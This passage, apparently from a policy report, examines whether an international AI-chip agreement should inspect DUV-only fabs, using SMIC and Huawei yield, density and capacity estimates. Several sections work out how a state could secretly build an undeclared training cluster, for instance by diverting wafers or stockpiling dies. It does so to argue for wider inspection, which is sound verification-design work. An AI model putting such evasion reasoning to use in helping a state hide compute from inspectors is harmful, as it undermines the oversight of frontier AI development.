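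N+3's measurements fit the 7nm label better than the 5nm one. STEEL Team and colleagues put TSMC's 5nm process at roughly 138 million transistors per mm², so N+3's density is only about a fifth of the way from N6's to 5nm's. Its finest wires are also farther apart than in TSMC's 5nm process. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* likewise finds N+3 closest to an improved 7nm process.

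"5nm-class" fairly describes only where SMIC is heading. The dispute is a reason for an agreement to avoid process names altogether, since the same company used both labels for the same process within six months.

Comparing processes by a single dimension can also mislead. The finest wires in N+3 have a tighter pitch than the 36 nm used in current chips made on Intel's newest process, 18A. But 18A is much denser overall, partly because Intel moved the power wiring to the back of the wafer and no longer needs such tight wires on the front. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* adds that 18A is considerably more efficient.

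### Which process Huawei's accelerators use

A fab that can make phone processors may still struggle to make accelerators, which are larger. Huawei's Ascend series is the best evidence that a DUV-only fab can supply AI chips.

TSMC made the original Ascend 910 with EUV, on N7+. US rules then cut Huawei off from TSMC, and two years later Huawei began selling the Ascend 910B. The 910B comes from mainland China and apparently uses SMIC's limited 7nm capacity, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Its logic die measures 665 mm², almost five times the area of the Kirin 9030.

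Sources disagree about which SMIC process the accelerator uses. One Tom's Hardware article reported that it was believed to be N+1, while a later one says it is SMIC's second-generation 7nm process, which would be N+2. N+2 seems more likely, because an accelerator needs on-chip memory, which the known N+1 chip largely lacked. Neither process uses EUV.

The Ascend 910C combines two dies of about the same size. Tsai and Li of the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES say it is made on SMIC's N+2 process. But according to Notebookcheck, a teardown found TSMC dies inside, which Huawei reportedly obtained through a shell company. Counting all 910C sales as SMIC's output would therefore overstate what SMIC can make.

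The current generation, the Ascend 950, is a better test because Epoch AI, a research group, expects it to depend much more on SMIC. Like the previous generation, it has two logic dies, but each is only about 400 mm². Epoch thinks Huawei shrank them because large dies yield poorly at SMIC. The 950 was in mass production by August 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *华为AI芯片来时的路*, a Chinese account of Huawei's chip program. It is unclear whether SMIC makes it on N+2 or N+3, but an EUV-only threshold would miss the fab in either case.

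### Where the cost and yield figures come from

Many articles say that only 20 to 33 percent of SMIC's chips work and that they cost 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's. These figures come from a few anonymous sources who were talking about different things in 2024.

The 40 to 50 percent figure first appeared in the Financial Times in February 2024. Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei* attributes it to three people connected to Chinese chip designers. The figure refers to SMIC's prices for 5nm and 7nm products, which may differ from its costs because a fab can charge less than it spends if it is subsidized, and more if its customers cannot go to TSMC. The 5nm price was also for a product not yet on sale, and the first N+3 chip went on sale almost two years later.

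The same newspaper report said that SMIC's 7nm yield was less than a third of TSMC's. If 90 percent of TSMC's dies worked, for example, SMIC's yield would be below 30 percent. Asia Times reported that other engineers were more optimistic at the time and thought SMIC might reach 50 percent at 7nm and 30 to 40 percent at 5nm.

Wccftech, citing the brokerage Kiwoom Securities, later applied the "one-third of TSMC's" figure to 5nm, although the figure originally described a different process. Fedasiuk and Torres's estimate for SMIC's 5nm process probably also combines the 2024 price premium with a yield for a 7nm chip.

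The 20 percent yield in that estimate seems to come from a 2024 Korean report about the Ascend 910B. As Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* explains, the report can be translated as saying either that four out of five chips were defective or that they only had some defects. The difference is large because a maker can switch off the faulty cores in an accelerator and sell it as a slower product. According to the article, the total yield was probably not that low, since production would then have made no financial sense.

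In February 2025 the Financial Times, as quoted by Wccftech, reported that the yield on Huawei's "latest AI chips" had risen to nearly 40 percent, from 20 percent a year earlier. Tsai and Li take these chips to be the 910C and say that the improvement made the Ascend line profitable for the first time and that the next target was 60 percent. But by their own figures Huawei made no 910Cs in 2024, so the earlier 20 percent must refer to test production or to the 910B. If the 40 percent includes any of the TSMC dies, SMIC's own yield was probably lower.

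All these accelerator yields are for very large dies, and the same process would do better on smaller ones. In the simplest model, defects fall at random and any defect ruins a die. The yield is then

Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. The table applies this formula to a die the size of the 910B's, the 950's and the Kirin 9030's.

| Yield at 665 mm² (Ascend 910B) | Same process at 400 mm² (Ascend 950) | Same process at 140 mm² (Kirin 9030) |
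|---|---|---|
| 20% | 38% | 71% |
| 40% | 58% | 82% |

On this model, Huawei's smaller die would raise the yield from 40 to 58 percent with no improvement at the fab. Real yields also depend on how defects cluster and how many faulty cores a buyer will accept, but a yield figure means little without the die size.

There is even less evidence about N+3's yield. Wccftech covered a rumor that SMIC's 5nm process yields 60 to 70 percent, along with a tipster's claim that the rumor's source had made it up. That yield would not be absurd for a phone chip, but nothing supports it. SMIC's finances don't suggest that low yields are ruining the company. Its quarterly profit nearly tripled to $479 million in mid-2026, and it was raising prices (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). However, most of SMIC's output is older chips, so this is weak evidence about N+3.

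If the 2024 figures were right and the premium applied to whole wafers, a working 7nm die from SMIC would have cost more than four times as much as one from TSMC. That price would deter most commercial buyers, but Huawei has kept buying.

### Denser processes without EUV

SMIC has not published a plan for what follows N+3. STEEL Team and colleagues worked out what SMIC could do with the techniques other chipmakers have already used.

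A next process, called N+4, would start with shorter cells. SMIC could run four wires through each cell on the lowest layer instead of five and halve the space between the two types of transistor, as Intel and TSMC have done. It could also space the gates 54 nm apart, as Intel did without EUV. A further process, N+5, would move power wiring to the back of the wafer.

| Process | Gate pitch | Cell height | Million transistors per mm² |
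|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N6 | 57 nm | 240 nm | 107.7 |
| SMIC N+3 | 57 nm | 228 nm | 113.4 |
| SMIC N+4, projected | 54 nm | 198 nm | 137.8 |
| SMIC N+5, projected | 53 nm | 170 nm | 163.6 |

By these estimates, N+4 would match TSMC's 5nm process, and N+5 would match the faster, less dense version of Intel's 18A. The projected densities are the N+3 figure scaled by the area of the smaller cell, so their accuracy depends on the assumed dimensions. The projections do not include dates or yields. STEEL Team and colleagues consider each change plausible alone but expect N+4 to be harder than N+3 was, because the difficulties add up. N+5 would also require SMIC to thin wafers and align patterns on both sides of them.

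N+4 is the more important of the two for an agreement. If SMIC gets it into production, a fab without EUV could match the density of the TSMC processes that made most AI chips in 2025, although not necessarily their efficiency or cost.

### Huawei's stacked chips

Huawei is also trying to get more out of SMIC's existing processes. Its method, LogicFolding, spreads a circuit over two dies bonded face to face, so signals take a short vertical path instead of a long horizontal one. The shorter wires reduce delay and power use.

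The first product is the Kirin 9050 Pro, which went into Huawei's Mate 90 phones in autumn 2026. Huawei says transistor density rose 55 percent on the same process. Li (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*, reports Huawei's claim that, at equal performance, power fell by 66 percent in the part of the chip that runs AI models and by 41 percent in the main processor cores.

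Huawei says transistor density rose from 155 million to 238 million per mm², according to 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), a Chinese news report. But the starting figure is for the Kirin 9030 Pro, where the teardown measured 113.4 million, so Huawei must be counting differently. It also divides the transistors on both dies by the area of one. The two dies measure about 121 mm² each and use 241 mm² of silicon in total, compared with about 140 mm² in the Kirin 9030.

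Stacking therefore fits more transistors into a package but does not increase the number made per wafer. A fab that switched to stacked chips would have to process more silicon for each chip. The gain in efficiency could still justify the extra silicon, especially for accelerators, which run hot and use a lot of power.

How much logic Huawei has stacked is disputed. Downing (2026) points out in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* that the lower die is mostly cache and input-output circuits. Bùi, in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, describes each major block as spanning both dies, with most of the fastest core's calculating circuits on top and its caches directly underneath. These accounts are compatible. In this first version, Huawei seems mainly to have put memory under logic, as the US chip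 designer AMD already does, but with much denser connections.

According to the teardown Bùi describes, the upper die was made on N+3 and the lower one on N+2, although neither company has confirmed this. If that is right, an older DUV process can make a useful part of a newer chip. An agreement that covered only a state's best process would miss some of the fabs that supply such chips.

Huawei's roadmap goes much further, reaching 295 million transistors per mm² in 2031 by the same generous method of counting. STEEL Team and colleagues think the last increase in density would require a third layer of logic, some use of EUV, or much denser DUV patterning. They calculate that AMD's MI450X accelerator already reaches 460 million in 2026 by the same method.

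### The spread to other fabs

SMIC is so far the only company in China known to make 7nm-class logic in volume, but that may change. STEEL Team and colleagues report, without giving a source, that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong and HLMC, two related chipmakers in Shanghai, because the government directed it to. Hua Hong completed its purchase of about 97.5 percent of HLMC in September 2026 (Chen, 2026, *Hua Hong Grace completes Huali Micoelectronics acquisition, state parent raises stake*). The purchase put the two reported licensees under one owner, but it doesn't confirm the license.

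James still called SMIC China's only 7nm-class foundry in August 2026. Both accounts could be true, since a licensee with the full recipe still needs time to install equipment and raise its yield. During that time, the fab would have a documented 7nm process but no accelerators to show an inspector.

Huawei is also building its own fabs. SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei is working with SMIC on process technology and that export controls do not cover all of these sites. A list of declarable fabs that named only SMIC's plants could be out of date within a few years.

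## How many accelerators a DUV-only fab could supply

A fab without EUV machines that processes 5,000 wafers a month could make enough logic dies each year for several hundred thousand H100-equivalents. Such a fab is small compared with TSMC, which processes about 1.3 million wafers a month on its old and new processes together, according to Heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. The number of working accelerators would be lower, because each one also needs packaging and memory, and China is short of the best memory.

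### The output of one small line

The calculation is a chain of multiplications:

Output per year = wafers per month × 12 × dies per wafer × yield × packaging yield × performance per die

Take a die of 665 mm², the size Huawei used in the Ascend 910B and 910C. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², enough for 106 such dies if none of it went to waste. But rectangular dies don't fit neatly into a circle, so engineers subtract a term for the edge:

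dies per wafer = πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A)

With a diameter d of 300 mm and a die area A of 665 mm², this gives 80 dies per wafer. The line starts 60,000 wafers a year, which makes 4.8 million dies. If 30 percent work, 1.44 million are usable. An Nvidia A100, which TSMC made without EUV, has about 0.32 of an H100's computing power on one die. If each working die matched an A100, the year's output would equal about 460,000 H100s in computing power, before any packaging losses.

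The yield is the least certain of these numbers. In the random-defect model, Y = e^(−D × A), a 30 percent yield on a 6.65 cm² die means about 0.18 defects per cm². The table repeats the calculation for lower and higher defect densities. It also shows the same line making 400 mm² dies like those in the Ascend 950, each worth about 0.25 H100-equivalents.

| Defects per cm² | Yield at 665 mm² | H100-equivalents a year | Yield at 400 mm² | H100-equivalents a year |
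|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 790,000 | 67% | 1,450,000 |
| 0.18 | 30% | 460,000 | 48% | 1,050,000 |
| 0.3 | 14% | 210,000 | 30% | 650,000 |

So a change in the chip's design can matter as much as a change in the fab. Besides its better yield, the smaller die wastes less of the wafer's edge, and Huawei's newer design provides slightly more computing power per square millimeter. A fab gains more from switching designs when its process has more defects, and at 0.3 defects per cm², output triples. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considers the same strategy of smaller dies and advanced packaging, together with a doubling of SMIC's wafer output, as a way for China to offset its older processes.

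### Checking the inputs

The range of defect densities looks about right for SMIC. To illustrate the problem of large dies, Epoch AI assumes a 70 percent yield for a 137 mm² phone chip, which implies 0.26 defects per cm². At the pessimistic end, Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* reports that four out of five AI dies SMIC makes for Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, miss their targets. Some of those dies work but run too slowly or need too much voltage, so Cambricon could sell them as lesser products. At the optimistic end, TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%*, a Chinese commentary, puts SMIC's 7nm-class yield at just over 50 percent in 2025, without giving a die size.

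The figure of 0.32 H100-equivalents per die is a little low for Huawei's designs. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and gives the number of each model. An Ascend 950 performs a quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, about half as many as an H100. Subtracting the 950s' share from the total leaves 0.79 H100-equivalents for each two-die 910C, or 0.39 per die. With that figure, the example line would supply about 570,000 H100-equivalents a year instead of 460,000.

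In the spring of 2025, about 75 percent of 910Cs survived packaging, according to CSIS's industry sources, as relayed in Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. Epoch AI assumes 80 percent for Huawei's production in 2024 and 2025. Each failure wastes two good logic dies and usually the memory beside them. At 75 percent, the 1.44 million dies yield 540,000 finished accelerators with two dies each, and the total falls from 460,000 to about 350,000 H100-equivalents.

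### How much capacity China has

China's real 7nm-class capacity is several times larger than the example, but nobody outside the industry seems to know how large. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC would be able to process 45,000 wafers a month at 7nm and below by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. SemiAnalysis called the estimate conservative.

A few months later, Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* gave a much lower number. Its sources said the whole country was making fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers a month and wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years. The bank UBS, cited in Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*, put all Chinese capacity at 28nm and below at 30,000 to 50,000 wafers. Most of that would be 28nm and 22nm, so UBS's figure fits Nikkei's better than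 SemiAnalysis's. Part of the gap may be the difference between installed capacity and actual output, since a fab can have machines it doesn't yet run well.

The TMTPost article gives a target of 70,000 wafers a month for SMIC's N+2 process alone by the end of 2026. It translates this into 2.6 million AI chips a year, or only about three per wafer. Either most of those wafers would carry something else or one of the numbers is wrong. The article's figures for Huawei's share are also inconsistent, so it only weakly supports the higher estimates.

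Even the lowest estimate would allow for many accelerators. At a yield of 30 percent, 20,000 wafers a month of 665 mm² dies would provide 1.8 million H100-equivalents a year before packaging. SMIC doesn't use its wafers that way because phone processors are smaller and make better business sense on an immature process. In SemiAnalysis's baseline scenario, SMIC modestly increases the capacity it gives to Ascend dies, which take up at most 20,000 wafers a month.

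AI chip designers also compete with each other for what remains. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes this shortage as a more immediate problem for China than chip design. According to Nikkei Asia, central and local governments help decide how much capacity each designer gets, and Huawei gets the most. They could therefore direct more wafers to accelerators without adding fab capacity.

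Heise reports that Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, can now also make 7nm-class chips and should reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. That is about the capacity of the example line.

### Which dies SMIC made

An estimate of SMIC's output has to exclude the dies Huawei obtained from TSMC. SemiAnalysis counts more than 2.9 million of them, made in breach of export controls, while CSIS's government sources say there were more than 2 million.

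SemiAnalysis also estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly the single-die 910B, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Those shipments contain roughly 2 million dies. Even after packaging losses, TSMC's dies could have supplied nearly all of those shipments.

SMIC was making dies too, and SemiAnalysis expected its 2025 output to be enough for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, more than Huawei had the memory to use. But outside analysts find it hard to tell how many of Huawei's dies came from SMIC and how many from TSMC. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, an earlier SemiAnalysis report, Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) thought TSMC's contribution was small compared with SMIC's. Within a year, SemiAnalysis was describing the TSMC dies as what kept Huawei supplied through 2024 and 2025.

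The 2026 figures are clearer because Huawei has a new chip. SMIC makes the Ascend 950PR on N+3, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. The 950DT uses the same logic die with faster memory. The table shows Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026, with H100-equivalents for each model calculated from Epoch's figures.

| Accelerator | Units in 2026 | Logic dies | Memory | H100-equivalents |
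|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | SMIC | Slower type, not HBM | 380,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | SMIC | HBM, mostly Chinese | 160,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | TSMC or SMIC | Stockpiled or smuggled HBM | 340,000 |

If all the 910C dies came from the TSMC stockpile, SMIC's contribution is about 540,000 H100-equivalents. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate of similar scale, from researchers who expected Chinese fabs to make fewer than half a million accelerators comparable to Nvidia's H200 in 2026. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 but has more memory.

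One SMIC line of about 5,000 wafers a month could make all 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026. These contain 2.14 million logic dies, and SMIC would need about 2.85 million working dies to allow for packaging losses at the 910C's rate. A wafer holds about 143 dies. SMIC would use 3,400 wafers a month at 0.18 defects per cm² and 5,500 at 0.3.

### Why counting lithography machines gives too high a number

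In an American Enterprise Institute paper, Fedasiuk and Torres estimate capacity from the equipment instead. ASML shipped 129 immersion machines in 2024, and Chinese buyers accounted for 70 percent of its immersion sales, so they bought about 90. A machine that exposes 275 wafers an hour nonstop makes 2.4 million passes a year. Fedasiuk and Torres conclude that the machines China bought that year could sustain several million 7nm-class wafer starts.

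The arithmetic is roughly right. Ninety machines would make 216 million passes a year, enough for 2.7 million wafers at 80 passes each, or 225,000 wafers a month. But this is almost four times SemiAnalysis's estimate of SMIC's capacity for 2026 and more than ten times the output Nikkei's sources described.

The paper calls 2.4 million passes a theoretical ceiling, and in practice machines stop for maintenance and wait for wafers. More importantly, most of the 90 machines probably don't make 7nm-class logic. McGuire (2025) says in *Protecting the Foundation*, testimony to a US congressional subcommittee, that they went mainly to China's national champions. Of the four champions McGuire names, YMTC and CXMT make memory, and SMIC runs large 28nm lines as well as its 7nm ones.

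Some of the machines may not have been running. China bought 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022 and 90 in 2024, an increase that McGuire describes as stockpiling ahead of tighter controls. A new machine also needs a clean room and matching equipment for etching, deposition and inspection, much of which US companies can no longer sell to China's advanced fabs.

The paper also makes a more modest and much safer claim, that China's machines can almost certainly print the 1.6 million logic dies Huawei wants in 2026. At 24 good dies per wafer, that takes 67,000 wafers and 5.3 million passes. Two or three machines could do this at their theoretical maximum speed, or five at half that speed. The example line would need about the same number of machines. A state could therefore equip a fab large enough to matter with a few percent of the immersion machines China bought in 2024.

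### Memory and packaging as limits

For Huawei's best accelerators, memory has been a tighter limit than logic. A 910C has eight stacks of HBM. The example line makes enough dies to attempt to package 720,000 910Cs a year, which would require about 5.8 million stacks. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT, the main Chinese producer of HBM, to make only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 accelerators. It calculated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs that year with unlimited HBM.

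Huawei relied on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) through 2025. China had bought about 13 million HBM stacks by then, including 7 million that Samsung delivered in the month between when the US announced controls in December 2024 and when it began enforcing them. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

SemiAnalysis predicted that Huawei would then make fewer than a million accelerators a year. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million is higher largely because it includes the 950PR, which doesn't use HBM. The 950PR probably uses something close to LPDDR, the memory in phones and laptops, which CXMT makes in large quantities. Its memory moves data at 1.6 terabytes a second, half the speed of the 910C's. Huawei sells the 950PR for prefill, the stage in which a model processes a prompt, because prefill needs a lot of calculation for each byte of data.

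The 950PR is less useful for most other work, and SemiAnalysis considers its type of memory unsuitable for leading language models. The chip would still add to a state's total computing power. It accounts for half of Huawei's expected units in 2026 and over 40 percent of their H100-equivalents.

The HBM shortage should also ease. Epoch AI, using SemiAnalysis's forecasts, projects that CXMT will increase the wafers it assigns to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, it could make 12 to 18 million in 2030. An agreement may therefore be able to rely on the shortage for only a few years.

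Packaging is a weaker limit. China has large packaging companies with decades of experience, and US export controls don't cover most of the machines for the newest methods of joining dies. Large packages with many dies still fail often, which wastes money and dies but doesn't stop production.

### The case for an EUV-only threshold

Even if these numbers are right, defenders of an EUV-only threshold can argue that DUV production is too small to justify inspecting more fabs. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's 2026 output at 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank cited by the Hudson Institute, estimates that Huawei will make only 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing capacity as the United States.

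Huawei's output is likely to fall relative to Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, which it describes as a very aggressive assumption. Even then, the computing power of Huawei's output would fall from 4 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

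H100-equivalents also overstate the usefulness of Huawei's chips, because they measure peak speed and leave out software. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. A secret cluster that cannot finish a training run is much less dangerous than its peak speed suggests.

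Besides the fab, a cheat would have to hide a packaging plant and a supply of HBM, which only a handful of companies make. It would also need to keep its lithography machines running, which McGuire thinks China probably couldn't do without ASML's engineers. Since inspectors would need to catch the cheat at only one of these stages, they could watch the memory makers and packaging plants, as the MIRI draft already proposes, and leave DUV logic fabs alone.

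This is a serious argument and may be enough for some agreements. If the aim is to stop a state from secretly matching the world's leading AI companies, a few percent of Nvidia's output is a small risk. A state that cheated would also give up chips that its own companies badly want. Nikkei Asia's sources doubt that China can meet its domestic demand even after a drastic expansion.

### Why market share is the wrong measure

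The comparison with Nvidia assumes that Nvidia's production is unrestricted. If an agreement capped chip production or banned large training runs, a state that cheated by keeping undeclared accelerators would compete only with whatever the agreement still allowed other states, which could be very little.

Most of the limits in proposed agreements are also absolute numbers. The MIRI draft's cap on training runs, for example, doesn't rise when Huawei's market share falls. In the Council on Foreign Relations' scenario, that share halves between 2026 and 2027 while the number of Huawei chips doubles.

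The fab's output is best compared with the size of cluster the agreement is meant to prevent. Under the original assumptions (80 dies per wafer, 30 percent yield, 0.32 H100-equivalents per die and 75 percent packaging yield), each wafer produces 5.8 H100-equivalents. The next table shows what clusters of different sizes would need from a line that is already running. The last column compares the memory they need with the 2 million HBM stacks that SemiAnalysis expected from CXMT in 2026.

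| Secret cluster, in H100-equivalents | Wafers | Production time at 5,000 a month | HBM stacks | Share of CXMT's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 170 | 1 day | 17,000 | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 1,700 | 11 days | 170,000 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 17,000 | 3.5 months | 1.7 million | 83% |

The smallest cluster in the table would reach the MIRI draft's limit in about twelve days, and a fab could make its dies in a day. Even at a yield of 14 percent, making them would take less than three days. The largest cluster could perform more than 800 times the banned number of operations in 100 days. Both computing estimates assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the peak speed.

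Monitoring memory would work well against the largest cluster, which needs most of a year's Chinese HBM, but badly against the smallest, where inspectors would have to notice that less than 1 percent of the stacks were missing. A state could also use accelerators like the 950PR, which contain no HBM. These would make a worse training cluster, but an agreement should not depend on how much worse. Inspectors would also find them harder to recognize as AI chips, since according to the MIRI draft, large HBM capacity will probably be one of the main signs.

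Stockpiles weaken the argument further, because logic dies and memory stacks don't have to be made in the same year as the accelerator. Much of Huawei's production in 2024 and 2025 used dies TSMC had already made and memory Huawei had bought before the controls. An uninspected DUV fab could do the same during a memory shortage by storing its surplus dies until memory became available. After three years, the example line would have 4.3 million good dies, equivalent to nearly 1.4 million H100s before packaging.

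High cost is not much of a barrier for a government either. Patel and colleagues think China's advanced logic fabs need subsidies to be viable, but that the subsidies are tiny compared with what China has spent on electric vehicles, steel and solar panels. They estimated that Huawei's network of fabs would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024. Huawei also expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

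Patel and colleagues also argued in 2024 that China already had enough AI chips to build the world's largest training cluster if it brought them together. Many of those chips were imported from Nvidia, so this is not evidence about DUV fabs alone. But it illustrates why a national total, or a share of the world total, can be misleading, because a state with far fewer chips than its rival could still have the larger cluster if it put most of them in one place.

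Huawei is designing for clusters on that scale. Convequity's *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Roadmap & System level performance data* describes a planned Atlas 950 SuperCluster of more than 520,000 Ascend 950DTs, equivalent to about 265,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make fewer 950DTs than that in 2026, and links between distant chips may be too slow for the cluster to use them all efficiently. Clusters built with the next generation could need fewer chips. Huawei plans to double performance with the Ascend 960 and has moved the 960DT forward by three quarters, to early 2027, according to Ma (2026) in *China's chip push gains momentum*, an article in the state-run Global Times.

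The DeepSeek failure is a stronger objection than the cost, because software is harder to buy than wafers, but the objection probably won't hold for long. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's software could become competitive as Chinese developers, short of other chips, find and fix its faults. A state preparing to cheat could fix the software openly on declared Ascends before running anything on hidden ones.

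Declaring SMIC's fabs would be useful even though their locations are well known, because outsiders are unsure how much they produce. SemiAnalysis and Nikkei's sources disagree about China's advanced capacity around the end of 2025 by at least 25,000 wafers a month, five times the size of the example line. With that much uncertainty about fabs that analysts already study closely, a state could divert the wafers for a 10,000-chip cluster without changing any outside estimate. Inspectors would need production records to notice the diversion, and under an EUV-only threshold they would have no right to see them.

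## How old a process can be and still matter for AI

A fab doesn't need a 7nm process to supply a large AI cluster. Matching the computing power of 100,000 H100s would take about 790,000 of Nvidia's V100s, which TSMC made on a 12nm process. The V100s alone would draw about 240 megawatts, compared with 70 for the H100s, but a determined government could supply that much power. At 28nm, the extra chips and power needed would be greater and much harder to estimate, so whether 28nm fabs matter depends mostly on how much computation the agreement allows.

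### Real accelerators from 7nm to 28nm

The table compares the H100 with accelerators made on progressively older processes. The speeds are peak rates for 16-bit arithmetic, except the M40's, which is for 32-bit.

| Accelerator | Process | Die area | Maximum power | Trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 4N (5nm-class) | 814 mm² | 700 W | 990 |
| A100 | 7nm | 826 mm² | 400 W | 312 |
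| V100 | 12nm | 815 mm² | 300 W | 125 |
| P100 | 16nm | 610 mm² | 300 W | 21 |
| M40 | 28nm | 601 mm² | 250 W | 6.8 |
| Google's first TPU | 28nm | at most 331 mm² | 75 W | 23 |

Most of these figures come from the makers. NVIDIA (2017) covers the V100, P100 and M40, and NVIDIA (2020) covers the A100 except for its power, which comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Unveils Its Next-Generation 7nm Ampere A100 GPU for Data Centers*. NVIDIA first gave preliminary speeds for the H100, so the table uses the final ones collected by Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer. The P100's 16-bit speed is from Techgage's *NVIDIA Launches ‘Hopper’ GPU Architecture, H100 Becomes New AI-focused Flagship*.

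Unlike the other chips discussed here, Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) was built only for inference, which means running a model that has already been trained (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017, *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*). It performs 92 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers and a quarter as many on 16-bit ones. It has no floating-point arithmetic, which virtually all training used at the time, so the M40 is a better guide to training at 28nm. The TPU shows how much arithmetic a 28nm die can do when its designers leave out nearly everything else. Google took only 15 months to design, build and deploy it.

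### Matching 100,000 H100s

In 16-bit arithmetic, one H100 matches 7.92 V100s (990 / 125). Matching 100,000 H100s therefore takes 792,000 V100s, which draw 238 MW at 300 watts each.

The wafer counts below use the dies-per-wafer formula and the random-defect model, with 0.1 defects per cm². That defect density is at the optimistic end for SMIC's 7nm-class processes but probably fair for older, mature ones. It gives a yield of about 44 percent for the largest dies. Switching off faulty parts of a die would raise the yield. The A100, for example, uses only 108 of the 128 processor blocks on its die. The table ignores packaging losses.

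| Accelerator | Chips | Wafers | Power of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 100,000 | 3,600 | 70 MW |
| A100 (7nm) | 317,000 | 11,600 | 127 MW |
| V100 (12nm) | 792,000 | 28,000 | 238 MW |
| P100 (16nm) | 4.7 million | 97,000 | 1,400 MW |
| M40 (28nm) | 14.6 million | 290,000 | 3,600 MW |
| First TPU (28nm) | 4.3 million | 34,000 | 320 MW |

The example line of 5,000 wafers a month would need less than six months to make the V100s, a year and a half to make the P100s, and almost five years to make the M40s.

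The rest of the server needs power too. In Jouppi and colleagues' table of test machines, a server with eight 28nm Nvidia dies is rated at 1,838 watts, about 50% more than the dies alone. Cooling and networking use additional power.

12nm and 16nm are almost the same process, so the practical limit can't fall between them, even though these products suggest it does.

### How much of the gap is design

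TSMC treats 12nm as a refinement of its 16nm family, with the same 64 nm wire pitch. By NVIDIA's figures, the P100 (16nm) has 25 million transistors per mm² and the V100 (12nm) has 26 million. Yet the V100 is almost six times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic on the same 300 watts.

Part of the V100's gain over the P100 comes from its die, which is a third larger. The V100 is 1.5 times as fast on ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and this factor includes the larger die, the slightly better process and a general redesign. The remaining factor of about four, for 16-bit work, came from a new type of circuit called a tensor core.

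Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices. In each clock cycle, a tensor core multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices of 16-bit numbers and adds the result to a third matrix, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. Nvidia's V100 has 640 tensor cores. Nvidia added them without moving to a substantially better process, so a state designing a new accelerator for a 16nm fab could include them too.

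The factor of four is a peak figure, and real programs gained less. PC Gamer's *Nvidia reveals Volta GV100 GPU and the Tesla V100* reports Nvidia's claim that the V100 trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, 2.4 times as fast as the P100 and ran it 3.7 times as fast. Memory is probably one reason, because the rate at which the chip can read its memory rose by only a quarter, according to the Nvidia slides in *Volta Architecture* (2018), from OLCF, a US supercomputing center.

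Design and process are harder to separate in the step from the A100 to the H100. NVIDIA (2022) attributes the improvement to 22 percent more processor blocks, tensor cores that are twice as fast, and a clock about 1.3 times as fast. An 8-bit number format doubles the speed again for programs that can use it. NVIDIA says TSMC's newer process allowed the extra blocks and the faster clock. The faster tensor cores look like a design gain, but they also needed space on the die. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, compared with 54 billion on the A100, on a die of nearly the same size.

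### A modern design on an old process

Foundries publish figures that allow a rough estimate of how much more area and power today's designs would need on older processes. TSMC's annual report for 2024 compares the size and total power of a chip across its processes, with 55nm set to 1. A chip with an area of 0.035 at 5nm has an area of 0.11 at 16nm or 12nm, which is 3.1 times as large. Its power rises from 0.022 to 0.07, which is 3.2 times as much.

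The next table applies these ratios to the H100.

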